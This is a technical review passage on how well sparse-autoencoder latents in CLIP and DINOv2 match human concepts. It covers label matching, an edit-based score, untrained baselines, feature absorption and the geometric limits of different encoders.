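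Suppose 20 of 100 birds have striped bellies and the SAE has three relevant latents. The latents for streaks and bars fire on different birds with striped bellies, and their false positives are also on different birds.

| Latent | Striped bellies found | False alarms | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| patterned plumage | 18 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| lengthwise streaks | 12 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| crosswise bars | 8 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

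One-to-one matching selects the latent for patterned plumage, with an F1 of 0.75. FBMP with β = 0.5 starts with the latent for lengthwise streaks, which misses eight of the 20 striped bellies. The latent for crosswise bars finds all eight with one false alarm, for an F0.5 of 0.91, while patterned plumage could reach at most 0.33 on them. Together, streaks and bars find all 20 striped bellies with two false alarms, for an F1 of 0.95. If FBMP used F1 in step 2, it would start with patterned plumage and keep that latent's ten false alarms, so the group's F1 could not exceed 0.80.

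The published formula for a group's score joins the latents with AND. This is presumably a misprint, since the algorithm and the later test on edited images both use OR. With AND, the group of streaks and bars would never be active, so it would score zero.

Combining latents with OR also limits what a group can represent. Klotz and colleagues motivate groups with the example of an SAE that splits "striped belly" into one latent for stripes and another for bellies. But recovering the attribute would take an AND, because an OR would also flag striped backs and plain bellies. FBMP can therefore reassemble a concept that the SAE has split into kinds, such as streaked and barred, but not one it has split into a pattern and a body part. It also cannot use a latent as evidence against the concept, as the logistic regression in *Beyond SAEs* could.

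### Groups match labels better

Klotz and colleagues report the average F1 over all attributes, minus the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. The subtraction matters because their definition uses the same images to choose and score the latents, so some of the raw score is due to chance.

Groups of up to three latents scored higher than single latents for all four kinds of SAE and both models, on birds and objects alike. The gain was largest for DINOv2 on the bird attributes, where single latents scored low at every dictionary size. On CLIP's embeddings of COCO, JumpReLU gained less from groups than the other SAEs did.

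Grouping latents helps only if the latents complement one another. Klotz and colleagues also built groups from the latents with the highest individual F1. For Matryoshka SAEs on COCO, with ten latents per group, choosing latents this way lowered the adjusted score to 0.08 for a dictionary of 256 latents and 0.16 for one of 2,048. FBMP scored 0.34 and 0.40 in the same settings.

Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 latents per attribute in a TopK SAE trained on CLIP's bird embeddings. Half of the 312 attributes used no more than five, and very few used more than ten. Average scores levelled off at about three latents. They suggest that the SAE has not properly learned an attribute that needs more than ten.

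Part of the advantage of groups probably comes from the fixed number of active latents, whether or not the SAE has split the concept. With 32 active latents per photograph, the average latent is active on 25% of photographs in a dictionary of 128, but on only 0.8% in a dictionary of 4,096. The average bird attribute applies to about 10% of photographs. A latent with average activity in the largest dictionary could therefore be active on at most 8% of the birds with such an attribute, so even with perfect precision its F1 would be 0.14. Three such latents, each active on different photographs, would together reach 0.37. Some latents are active much more often than average, and the best match for a common attribute will usually be one of those, but a large dictionary still puts single latents at a disadvantage.

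Latents matched everyday objects better than bird attributes. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to COCO's shorter list of broader and more distinct classes, but other differences could also contribute. COCO has more than ten times as many training photographs, and non-experts can label objects such as giraffes more reliably than bird attributes such as a rufous belly.

The four photographs that most strongly activated the match for "giraffe" all showed giraffes, whether the match was one latent or a group and whether the dictionary had 256 or 2,048 latents. Among the bird attributes, the top four photographs for a group matched to cone-shaped bills were also all correct. But for "orange upperparts", three of the top four showed birds with orange plumage on the underside instead, so the group seems to detect orange wherever it is on the bird. For "purple underparts", which very few birds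 in the dataset have, none of the top four was correct.

### The gap to a dense probe

Klotz and colleagues checked whether the scores were low because the embeddings contain little information about bellies and bills. For each attribute, they trained a logistic regression on the whole embedding and computed the F1 of its yes-or-no predictions. On CLIP's bird embeddings, all four kinds of SAE scored well below this dense probe at every dictionary size, even with groups of latents. So the embeddings contain a good deal of information about the attributes that no single latent or small group isolates.

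The gap between a dense probe on the embedding and a group of latents combines two kinds of loss. An SAE can lose some of the information, or it can keep the information but spread it over more latents than a group is allowed to contain. A dense probe on all the latents would separate these. The comparison also favours the probe on the embedding, which learns a positive or negative weight for every number, while a group only combines on-off values with OR.

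To test whether on-off values caused the problem, Klotz and colleagues replaced FBMP with non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard matching method that uses the strength of each activation. On COCO, this method was competitive at small and medium dictionary sizes. On the bird attributes, its adjusted scores were close to zero, and with one latent it did worse than an untrained SAE. These results rule out one simple way of using activation strength, but not a better threshold for each latent.

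### Changing one attribute at a time

A latent can match a label without detecting what the label names. In a TopK SAE with 2,048 latents, the best match for "sports ball" was most active on four tennis photographs, one of which showed no ball. Adding more labelled photographs wouldn't necessarily expose the error, because tennis and balls often appear together. A more direct test is to remove the ball from a tennis photograph and see whether the latent stays active, which would show that it was detecting tennis.

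Klotz and colleagues built two sets of such edited pairs with Flux2, an image-generation model. For synCUB, they gave the model a photograph of a bird and another showing the desired attribute. They told it to change only that attribute, such as turning a solid breast spotted, and to keep the bird's identity, pose and background. After checks, 2,933 of 3,063 pairs remained, covering 43 attributes.

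For synCOCO, the model only removed objects, because adding a car to a kitchen, for example, would produce an implausible photograph. In each scene, the researchers chose to remove the kind of object with the fewest instances, or the largest one if tied. They kept 2,534 of 9,000 pairs, covering 79 of the 80 classes.

Their measure, the TAPAScore (Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score), uses the latents already matched to the attributes that the edit adds and removes. For each pair, the change in a group is +1 if the edit switches it on, −1 if the edit switches it off and 0 if its state stays the same. The score is

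TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

where Δ_add is the average change in the groups for added attributes and Δ_rem is the average change in those for removed ones.

Suppose 100 edits turn solid bellies into striped ones. The group for striped bellies switches on in 40 pairs and off in 5, so Δ_add is 0.35. The group for solid bellies switches off in 30 and on in 10, so Δ_rem is −0.20. The TAPAScore is 0.55. The maximum score is 2 on synCUB but 1 on synCOCO, where Δ_add is always zero, so scores on the two sets aren't directly comparable.

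A group that switched on and off at random would have an average change near zero, so it wouldn't get a high TAPAScore. The score could still be misleading if an edit disturbed latents for attributes it was supposed to leave alone, so Klotz and colleagues counted how often groups for untouched attributes changed state in either direction. With FBMP groups of up to three latents, they changed in 12% of cases on synCOCO and 21% on the bird photographs in synCUB. The researchers describe these rates as low, but a change in about one in five supposedly unrelated groups means that either the edits altered more than they should have or the latents aren't very selective.

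### When matching and editing disagree

The table describes how the scores of FBMP groups on birds changed with dictionary size.

| SAE | CLIP, label matching | CLIP, TAPAScore | DINOv2, label matching | DINOv2, TAPAScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | peaks at 512 | follows matching | peaks at 512 | fairly stable |
| Matryoshka | peaks at 256 | follows matching | peaks at 256, falls, partly recovers | highest at the largest sizes |
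| TopK | rises to 2,048 | peaks early, then falls sharply | rises to 2,048 | peaks at 256–512, then falls a little |
| JumpReLU | dips at 256, rises to 4,096 | roughly stable | rises to 4,096 | peaks at 256–512, then falls moderately |

Label matching and response to edits diverge most clearly for TopK on CLIP. As the dictionary grows to 2,048 latents, TopK's groups of latents match the labels better but respond less to the edits. Someone who chose an SAE by label matching alone would pick one of the least responsive versions.

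On COCO with CLIP, both scores improved up to between 512 and 1,024 latents. Beyond that, the TAPAScore fell for BatchTopK and TopK, and for JumpReLU at 4,096, although label matching held steady or kept improving. Matryoshka's TAPAScore rose until 2,048, but its scores were lower overall. With DINOv2, the decline on COCO was mild.

Klotz and colleagues also computed the correlation between the two scores across SAE types and dictionary sizes. On birds it was positive for every matching method, and strongest for FBMP with β = 0.5. On COCO it was near zero for groups and negative for single latents. In their introduction they describe the two scores as positively correlated, but this is true only for birds. For everyday objects, a better label match did not predict how a latent would respond when the object disappeared.

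Latents in large dictionaries may detect species, which could explain the TopK result on birds. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that CUB has 5,994 training photographs, or about 30 per species. With 32 active latents per photograph, the average latent is active on 749 photographs in a dictionary of 256, but on only 47 in a dictionary of 4,096, which is close to the number for a single species. Three latents for three species of sparrow, joined by OR, could match "striped belly" quite well. Repainting the belly leaves the head, bill and wings unchanged, so those latents would stay active and the TAPAScore would be low. Klotz and colleagues don't test this idea. It can't be the whole explanation, because the same arithmetic applies to DINOv2, where the decline was smaller.

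Other vision models use this shortcut on CUB. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, studied concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then use them to predict the class. They trained one version to compute each concept score from a small patch of the photograph, using labels that were identical for every bird of a species. Its scores for body, wing and tail concepts often relied on the head. In another version, which could use the whole image, covering the relevant body part barely changed the concept scores. Klotz and colleagues used labels for individual photographs, so the incentive to rely on species is weaker in their experiment but remains. If their dense probe also used this shortcut, part of its lead over the SAEs would come from recognising species.

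A simple check would be to match latents to attributes within a single species. Males and females often differ in plumage. If only one sex has a striped belly, a latent that detects striped bellies should distinguish the two, while a latent that detects the species would respond to both.

### Untrained SAEs and random activations

A measure of interpretability should give a trained SAE a higher score than one with random weights. Klotz and colleagues compared their trained SAEs on CLIP with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations. Label-matching scores were clearly lower in both controls, whether matching used one latent or three, and the TAPAScore was nearly zero.

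Three existing measures did less well. The MonoSemanticity score (MS), which measures how similar a latent's activating images are to one another, barely distinguished trained SAEs from the controls. The Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS), which trains a predictor to relate latents to labelled attributes, had the same problem on birds but not on COCO. CKNNA, which measures whether neighbouring images in the original embedding space remain neighbours in the SAE's latent space, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

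The CKNNA result may arise because random projections tend to preserve distances, so an untrained encoder can keep similar images close together even if none of its latents represents a concept. MS and FMS are designed to score individual latents, but Klotz and colleagues averaged them over a whole dictionary. The check shows that these averages are poor tests of an SAE, but the individual scores may still be useful for ranking latents within one.

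Comparing dictionary sizes by label matching still requires subtracting the untrained baseline, because the unadjusted score of untrained SAEs rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents, on both datasets and with both models.

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, ran a similar check with different measures. They compared TopK SAEs with a concept bottleneck model whose directions served as the human reference. Their results for DINOv2 were:

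| Measure | CUB, trained | CUB, random | ImageNet, trained | ImageNet, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| R² | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| F1 of the top 20 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Alignment | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.16 |

Coverage measures how much of the reference directions one can rebuild by adding SAE directions with non-negative weights. R² is the share of variation in the reference model's concept scores that a linear function of all the latents can predict. The F1 compares the concepts most active in an image with those linked to its most active latents. Alignment averages how closely individual latents resemble a reference concept in direction and activity.

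The random SAE has far higher coverage than the trained one because its directions are spread so widely that sums of them can reach almost any target, while the trained SAE's directions concentrate where the data lie. Ranking the SAEs by coverage alone would therefore put them in the wrong order. On birds, the random SAE has an R² of 0.77, not far below the trained SAE's 0.86, so even random latents preserve much of the information about bird attributes, as long as a probe can use all of them.

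A trained SAE should at least beat an untrained one. A harder control is an SAE trained with its decoder directions fixed at random values, which Korznikov and colleagues tested on language models. On a test that edits facts by changing latent values, these SAEs scored 0.57 to 0.62 at moderate and high numbers of active latents, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for fully trained SAEs. SAEs whose directions could move slightly, keeping a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, matched or exceeded the fully trained ones.

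This last control is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a concept unrelated to that starting point. In the simplified model used earlier, two groups of images lie six standard deviations apart along the concept's direction. Along a direction with a cosine of 0.6 to the concept, they would lie 3.6 apart, and a threshold would correctly classify 96% of images. The result is therefore better evidence that small adjustments are enough to make useful latents than that learning is unnecessary. Klotz and colleagues did not include partly frozen SAEs in their check, so it is unclear how much their matching score and TAPAScore depend on learned directions.

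### Noisy labels, faulty edits and few photographs

Inaccurate labels limit how well a latent can match them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) notes that a single crowdworker, not a bird expert, labelled each CUB photograph, and that one worker might call a belly red and another rufous. Saralajew and colleagues found photographs that show only the head but have labels for the body and tail. They also found that the labels of individual photographs agreed with the majority label for the species on about 82% of image–attribute pairs, and on only 84% when the annotators were certain. Some of this disagreement reflects real variation within a species, and the rest is error.

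Errors like these lower F1 even for a perfect latent. In one example from Klotz and colleagues, a group of latents for striped breasts detected a striped bird that the annotator had marked as not striped. Suppose 100 of 1,000 birds have striped bellies, and annotators mark 80 of them along with 18 others. A latent active on exactly the 100 striped birds would have an F1 of 0.81. A perfect dense probe would get the same score, so label noise doesn't explain why the SAEs fall below the actual probe, but it does limit what we can conclude from the absolute scores.

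Some of the edited photographs are faulty. For synCUB, a classifier flagged 54% of the pairs as doubtful, and people reviewed only those, removing 130. In a later blind check of 150 flagged and 150 unflagged pairs, reviewers rejected 20.7% of the flagged pairs and 10.7% of the unflagged ones. Klotz and colleagues estimate the remaining error rate at roughly 10%. If the blind sample came from all the generated pairs, however, about 490 of them would be faulty. Removing 130 would leave about 360 faulty pairs among the remaining 2,933, or one in eight. For synCOCO, people checked every pair before it entered the final set. They rejected 36% of the pairs that the classifier had passed, mostly because part of the object was still visible.

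Edited photographs may also look unusual to a vision model. The classifier's average F1 fell from 0.42 on real photographs to 0.28 on edited ones for bird attributes, and from 0.62 to 0.37 for COCO objects. A low TAPAScore can therefore mean that the edit failed, the picture looks artificial, or the latent detects something else. These problems affect all the SAEs trained on the same embeddings, so comparisons between dictionary sizes are more reliable than the absolute values.

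Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, with 16 or 32 active latents per image. Rocchi and colleagues likewise found the best balance with about twice as many latents as embedding dimensions. But the best size probably depends on the amount of training data. The bird SAEs were trained on 5,994 photographs, and those in *Beyond SAEs* on about 1.2 million. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka, larger dictionaries reconstructed new bird photographs worse than smaller ones did, a sign of overfitting. On COCO, reconstruction kept improving with size, but the response to edits declined in the largest dictionaries for three of the four kinds of SAE on CLIP. Having too few photographs may explain why large dictionaries did poorly on birds, but the decline on COCO must have another cause.

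## Why a concept can lack a latent of its own

One cause of the gap between single latents and dense probes is the training objective. An SAE is trained to reconstruct embeddings with few active latents, and a dictionary with a separate latent for every human concept is often not the best way to do that. Another possible cause is that some concepts don't have a shape in embedding space that one latent can pick out.

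### How "retriever" can silence "dog"

Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show dogs, and 30 of those dogs are retrievers. Every dog adds a vector d to the embedding, and every retriever also adds a vector r. Both vectors have length 1, and they are at right angles. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, analyse this arrangement for any general feature and a more specific one that never occurs without it. Applied to the dogs, their analysis compares these two dictionaries:

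| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the dog latent | d | d |
| Direction of the retriever latent | r | d + r |
| Active on a retriever | both | retriever latent only |
| Sum of latent values, all photographs | 130 | 100 |
| Recall of the dog latent | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every embedding perfectly. Under absorption, the dog latent's encoder computes (d − r)·x, which is 1 for a poodle and 0 for a retriever. For retrievers, the retriever latent adds the dog vector to the reconstruction instead. Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty by 23%, but it also makes the dog latent miss 30% of the dogs.

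Training can reach this state gradually. Let δ be the share of d that the retriever latent has taken over. On a retriever, the dog latent then has the value 1 − δ and the retriever latent has the value 1, so the average sum of values per photograph is

0.03 × (2 − δ) + 0.07

This total falls steadily from 130 to 100 as δ goes from 0 to 1, and reconstruction stays perfect throughout. Many SAEs fix the length of each decoder direction at 1, so absorption reduces the total by a little less. The retriever latent then needs a value of 1.41 to supply d + r, and the total falls to 112 instead of 100.

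If latents for terriers and spaniels take over another 35 dogs, the dog latent is active on only 35 of the 100. On a balanced test set with no false alarms, its lowest possible loss would be 0.55, within the range of the SPARC averages. The photographs that activate this latent would all show dogs, so a researcher who looked only at those would not see that it misses the other 65.

A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but its training still favors absorption. If one latent can represent what would otherwise take two, the freed slot among the k active latents can be used for something else in the image, such as grass or a collar, which lowers the reconstruction error.

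### Splitting and composition

If every dog in the training set belongs to a breed with its own latent, no photographs are left to activate a general dog latent. This is called complete feature splitting, and it requires a larger dictionary but no more active latents per image. With five equally common breeds, a single dog latent would leave most of each breed's own vector unreconstructed, while five breed latents can reconstruct everything with one active latent per photograph. Each breed latent then activates on only a fifth of the dogs, so its recall for "dog" is 0.20.

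Features can also combine when neither implies the other. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show stripes and 100 show a bird's belly, and 50 show both because the belly is striped. Separate latents for stripes and bellies activate 200 times in total. Adding a latent for striped bellies can reduce this to 150, because one latent replaces two in 50 photographs. A ReLU encoder can compute all three latents, using (s − b)·x, (b − s)·x and (s + b)·x − 1, where s stands for stripes and b for bellies.

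Each dictionary detects some labels well and others poorly. In the dictionary with the combined latent, that latent detects "striped belly" perfectly, but the latents for stripes and bellies each have a recall of 0.50. In the dictionary without it, the latent for stripes detects stripes perfectly, but its precision as a detector of striped bellies is only 0.50. Chanin and colleagues describe an example from language models, in which Bussmann and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first. The second SAE split a latent for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

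An embedding might also not encode which body part the stripes are on. If it were only the sum of vectors for the things in the picture, a bird with a striped belly and plain wings would have the same embedding as one with a plain belly and striped wings. No classifier using the embedding could then distinguish the two birds, and the latent would be missing because of the underlying model rather than the sparse autoencoder.

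Under a sparsity penalty, the absorbing dictionary has the lower loss even if a solver like ConSDL's finds the best values for each embedding. Better encoders would therefore not remove the incentive for absorption, although *Beyond SAEs* cites work by Sun and colleagues that links absorption and splitting to one-pass encoders.

### A spelling test in language models

Detecting absorption requires labels that are certainly right, so Chanin and colleagues used each word's first letter as its label. They trained a logistic probe for each of the 26 letters on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, and then looked for the matching latents in several hundred published SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. None of these SAEs matched the probes' average F1. The letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active latents, and the reverse in SAEs with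 many.

One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most such words but inactive on "short", for which the SAE had a separate latent. The direction of the "short" latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the first latent was on other S words, so it contributed about as much of the S direction. When the researchers set the "short" latent to zero, the model became much worse at naming the first letter of "short". Setting it to zero no longer had this effect if they first removed only the component along the probe's direction from the latent, so the "short" latent carried the information that the word starts with S.

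The same SAEs also contained ordinary splits. For the letter L, one SAE had a latent for lowercase and another for uppercase. Two latents are easy to find and combine, and a probe that used both had a clearly higher F1 than a probe that used only one. With absorption, the missing cases are spread over many latents for individual words, and each adds very little recall.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including TopK SAEs on another model, and its rate rose with dictionary size and with sparsity. Their count is conservative because it includes only words on which the letter latents did not activate at all and one other latent clearly dominated. They also found partial absorption in experiments on artificial data. When the strength of the general feature varied, its latent's value was 1.00 when the feature occurred alone and 0.22 when the specific feature was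 also present. The value was zero when the general feature was somewhat weaker (0.75). Partial absorption occurred even when the general feature was missing from 5% of the specific feature's appearances. An on-off probe would still count a value of 0.22 as a detection, but a TopK selection step might drop it.

Vision concepts also form hierarchies, and the calculation with dogs and retrievers applies to any kind of embedding. But the direct evidence for vision is weaker, because a photograph of a dog doesn't have a property as unambiguous as a word's first letter for every level of the hierarchy.

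### Signs of absorption in CLIP and DINOv2

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, looked for pairs of general and specific latents in SAEs on CLIP and DINOv2. Each SAE had about 6,144 latents, 64 of them active per image. The researchers linked two latents if the general one was active in at least 90% of the cases where the specific one was, giving more weight to cases where the specific one was strongly active. For the TopK SAEs, the links covered 2,120 latents on CLIP and 833 on DINOv2 after the researchers removed noisy groups.

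Even within these pairs, the two latents' values were poorly correlated in the TopK SAE, and the general latent was often the weaker one. If a retriever is strong evidence of a dog, a high value of the retriever latent should go with a high value of the dog latent. Grandien and colleagues call this mismatch soft absorption. Complete absorption was less common in the Matryoshka SAEs, but soft absorption still occurred. The trends were similar for CLIP and DINOv2, so the researchers attribute the problem mainly to SAE training rather than to the embeddings.

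The method can't show how common complete absorption is. If the dog latent doesn't activate on any retriever, the 90% rule never links it to the retriever latent, and the analysis leaves the pair out. It can also be reasonable for a general latent to activate weakly. One hierarchy placed an egg latent under a chicken latent, and a picture may clearly show an egg without showing which bird laid it.

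In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, however, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) give some evidence that broad latents do survive in DINOv2. They trained a ReLU SAE on the class token at each of the model's 40 layers and noted which ImageNet classes activated each latent. They then found the smallest WordNet category that contained all those classes and computed what share of the category's classes activated the latent. At layer 36, 90 latents responded to more than one class and covered a whole category, such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments.

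This measure counts classes, though, not images, so a latent can cover a category completely and still miss many of its images. Small categories are also easier to cover, such as whales, which have only two classes in ImageNet.

Some concepts may lack a latent of their own because the underlying model groups images differently than people do. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a CLIP latent that responded to car accidents, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. In DINOv2, the same images activated several latents for visual patterns such as crumpled metal, and no single latent covered them all. The paper suggests that CLIP learned to group these scenes from captions. Captions can also produce groups that few people would form from the images alone. Grandien and colleagues found a CLIP latent for "pool" that covered swimming pools, fishing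 ponds and billiard tables.

### The shapes that encoders can isolate

Absorption can occur even if every concept is a clean direction. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) describe a different problem. They argue that an SAE's encoder limits the shape of the region where a latent can be active, so a latent can isolate a concept only if the concept's embeddings fit that shape.

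A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active where w·x + b exceeds a threshold. This region is a half-space, which in two dimensions is everything on one side of a straight line. A TopK latent is active where its w·x is among the k largest. Making x longer multiplies all these products by the same factor, which doesn't change their order. Whether the latent is active therefore depends only on the direction of x from a central point, so its active regions are wedges that start at that point.

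To show the difference, Hindupur and colleagues placed six round clusters in a plane, spaced 60 degrees apart around the centre and alternating between distance 3 and distance 1. A straight line can separate any far cluster from the other five, but not a near cluster, because it lies inside the triangle formed by the far ones. Measured along the near cluster's own direction, its two far neighbours are at 3 × cos 60° = 1.5, and the cluster itself is at 1. A half-plane facing that way that includes the near cluster therefore also includes both neighbours, which gives a precision of 1/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.50. Tilting the line can exclude one neighbour and raise the F1 to 0.67, the highest any line can reach.

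In the experiment, ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 for a far cluster and at most 0.5 for a near one. TopK should have been able to separate all six clusters, since each has its own wedge, but its best latent isolated only the far cluster well. This is probably partly because the TopK SAEs could use at least four latents per point. Two numbers are enough to locate a point in a plane, so a separate latent for each cluster was unnecessary. Hindupur and colleagues report that TopK used two latents as coordinates for all the data.

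They designed another SAE, SpaDE, for concepts like the near clusters. Each latent i has a prototype w_i, which is a point in the embedding space, and the latent values are

z = Sparsemax(−λ‖x − w_i‖²)

Sparsemax takes a list of scores and returns the closest list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Scores far below the highest one become exactly zero. Suppose each of the six clusters has a prototype at its centre, and x is at the centre of a near cluster. The squared distance from x is 0 to its own cluster's prototype, 3 to those of the other two near clusters and 7 to those of the neighbouring far clusters. With λ = 1, the latent for x's own cluster is 1 and all the others are zero. With λ = 0.25, the latent for its own cluster is 0.83 and those for the other two near clusters are 0.08 each. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 for both kinds of cluster.

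The number of active latents can therefore vary from one input to the next. TopK fixes this number at k, which is a problem if some concepts vary in more dimensions than others. Hindupur and colleagues tested this on five clusters that varied in 6 to 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of the variation within a cluster only if k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

The two-dimensional example exaggerates the limits of half-spaces, because six clusters are crowded in a plane. In 768 dimensions, the centre of one cluster almost never lies inside the convex hull of the other five, so a half-space can isolate each centre. The usual dense probe also selects a half-space. When it detects an attribute well and a ReLU latent doesn't, as with the bird attributes, a suitable half-space exists but the SAE hasn't learned it.

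### Ten classes in DINOv2

Hindupur and colleagues also compared the four encoders on real embeddings of images from Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with 10 classes and about 1,500 images per class. DINOv2-base computed 261 vectors for each image, and each SAE had 200 latents. For every class, they looked at the five latents with the highest F1.

SpaDE had the best latents for all ten classes, and for four of them (tench, English springer, French horn and gas pump), a single latent reached an F1 of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU scores varied between classes, which the researchers take as a sign that some classes are easier to separate with a half-space than others. A linear probe on the same vectors would test this directly, because it is trained only to find the best half-space and doesn't also have to reconstruct the vectors.

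The result shows that one latent can isolate a class in real DINOv2 embeddings, and that changing the encoder can change the score for the same embeddings.

But these classes are an easy test because they differ so much from one another. A tench is a fish, for example, and a gas pump is a machine. The English springer is the only dog, so a latent for dogs in general, or even for furry animals, could reach an F1 of 1 for "English springer" here but would do badly on the full ImageNet, which has many dog breeds. There is also no general class with specific ones beneath it, so absorption can't be detected from the labels. And with 20 latents per class, an SAE has more than enough to give each class its own.

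The classes are also mutually exclusive, a restriction that Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge. Prototypes may work less well for scenes with several objects. Suppose a cat and a sofa each add a vector of length 1, at right angles, to the embedding of the whole image. The squared distance from the sum to a cat prototype is 1, and the squared distance to a prototype for cats on sofas is 0. If the SAE has both prototypes and λ is 1, only the second is active, so the cat latent doesn't detect the cat. SpaDE solves the problem of near clusters, but it can still replace the latent for a general concept with latents for combinations that include it.

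### Concepts as curves and regions

Each concept discussed so far has been a direction or a compact cluster, but Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that many concepts are curved surfaces along which a property changes gradually. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, they found that the days of the week formed a loop and colours formed a bowl, with hue varying around it.

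An SAE can represent such a surface in different ways. A loop in a plane needs only two dimensions, so a few latents that are active everywhere on it could serve as coordinates, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture. Each latent can instead cover one stretch of the loop, which they call tiling. If six latents each cover 60 degrees of the colour circle and "warm" applies to half of it, the best single latent detects a third of the warm colours, and three latents together detect them all. Neither capture nor tiling gives "colour" or "warm" a latent of its own.

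In Llama, the SAEs were somewhere between the two. Many latents with overlapping ranges shared each surface, and reconstructing a surface took far more latents than it had dimensions. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, and so were active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. The latents' directions were a poor guide to which ones belonged together. Statistics on which latents tended to be active together, or tended not to be, worked much better. This evidence comes from language models, but it suggests one reason two training runs can yield different latents with similar scores, which is that a loop can be divided into stretches in many ways.

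*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined a DINOv2 SAE with 32,000 latents, trained on all 261 vectors per image, with an average of about eight latents active per vector. The researchers used the Archetypal SAE method to make the latents more repeatable. Some of the findings fit the view that concepts are directions. Most of the latents were nearly at right angles to one another, and some pairs pointed in opposite directions, forming an axis with two meaningful ends.

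Other findings fit less well. More latents had similar directions than one would expect if the model had spread its features as far apart as possible. A few latents were active almost everywhere and encoded position in the image. The patch vectors of a single image formed a smooth, low-dimensional cloud, even after the researchers removed the position information.

Fel and colleagues call some of the latents that mattered most for classifying images "Elsewhere" concepts. Such a latent is active on the patches around an object but not on the object itself, and it becomes inactive if the object is removed from the image. It could pass a test of whether an image contains a rabbit, even though a map of where it is active would show the grass around the rabbit.

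Fel and colleagues propose an alternative as a working hypothesis. In a transformer, an attention head computes a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that add up to 1, so its output must lie within the region that those vectors enclose. The layer then adds the outputs of several heads, so an embedding is a sum of points, one from each region. The set of all such sums is called a Minkowski sum. One region might have different animals at its corners, another colours and a third textures, and a brown, fluffy rabbit would be near one corner of each. On this view, a concept is closeness to a corner, so an embedding can move towards "rabbit" only until it reaches that corner, whereas it could always move further if concepts were directions.

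### What one direction can still read

A single direction can still detect some concepts in these shapes. If the seven days lie evenly on a unit circle, a straight line can separate Wednesday from the other days, because Wednesday has a value of 1 along its own direction and its neighbours have only 0.62. Another line can separate the warm half of the colour circle from the cool half. A flat cut can isolate any corner of a convex region, so the concept "rabbit" is no harder to detect at a corner than along a direction.

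The difficult concepts for a single latent are those surrounded by others, like the near clusters in the plane. Grey would be one if it lay at the centre of a flat colour circle. An extra dimension can help. On a bowl-shaped surface, like the one for colours in Llama, a flat cut can also isolate a point in the middle. But a single direction can't give the position on a loop, since that takes two numbers.

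The success of linear probes supports this reply. Chanin and colleagues' probes could read the first letter along one direction even though no SAE had an equally good latent for it. Linear probes on CLIP and DINOv3 likewise detect most common visual concepts with high accuracy. However, a probe may use a direction that the model does not treat as a unit. With hundreds of dimensions and only a few well-separated classes, a linear probe could probably learn "tench or gas pump" too. Training probes on such arbitrary groups would be a useful control. If they did as well as probes for natural categories, a probe's success would be weak evidence of how the model organises its concepts.

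Comparing two dense probes, one linear and one based on distances to several prototypes, would help separate the explanations. If the prototype probe were clearly better on new images, the concept would have a shape that no half-space fits. If both probes did equally well but every individual latent did badly, the likely cause would be how the SAE divides the information.

ImageNet's breed labels can be used to test for absorption in the dog latent. One could collect the dogs that the linear probe detects but the dog latent misses. If absorption is the cause, the missed dogs should belong mostly to a few breeds, each with its own active latent whose direction contains part of the dog direction. If the dog latent covers too small a region, the missed dogs should be unusual-looking ones of many breeds.

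Testing whether latents each cover part of a curve requires pictures in which one property changes step by step, such as a car photographed from every side or a shirt recoloured around the colour circle. A latent that represents a direction should respond more strongly as the property increases. If the latents cover a curve, the response of each should rise and fall in turn. A yes-or-no label such as "red" can't distinguish the two cases, because either kind of latent could match it.

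## Scores that judge a latent without concept labels

A label probe can only find concepts that someone has labelled. SPARC had 8,192 latents and 432 labels, so even if every label had a different best latent, the probe gave no information about the other 7,760. Some latents that match no label may still be coherent, such as the CLIP latent for animals in close contact in *Beyond SAEs*. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the quality and detail of the annotations also limit their matching score.

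But a latent that matches no label may represent no particular concept, rather than an undiscovered one. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on embeddings of satellite images and compared the latents with 20 groups of mapped concepts, such as water and cropland. On one embedding model, 88% of the latents aligned with at most one group, and most with none. Even an SAE with random, frozen decoder directions gave a similar result.

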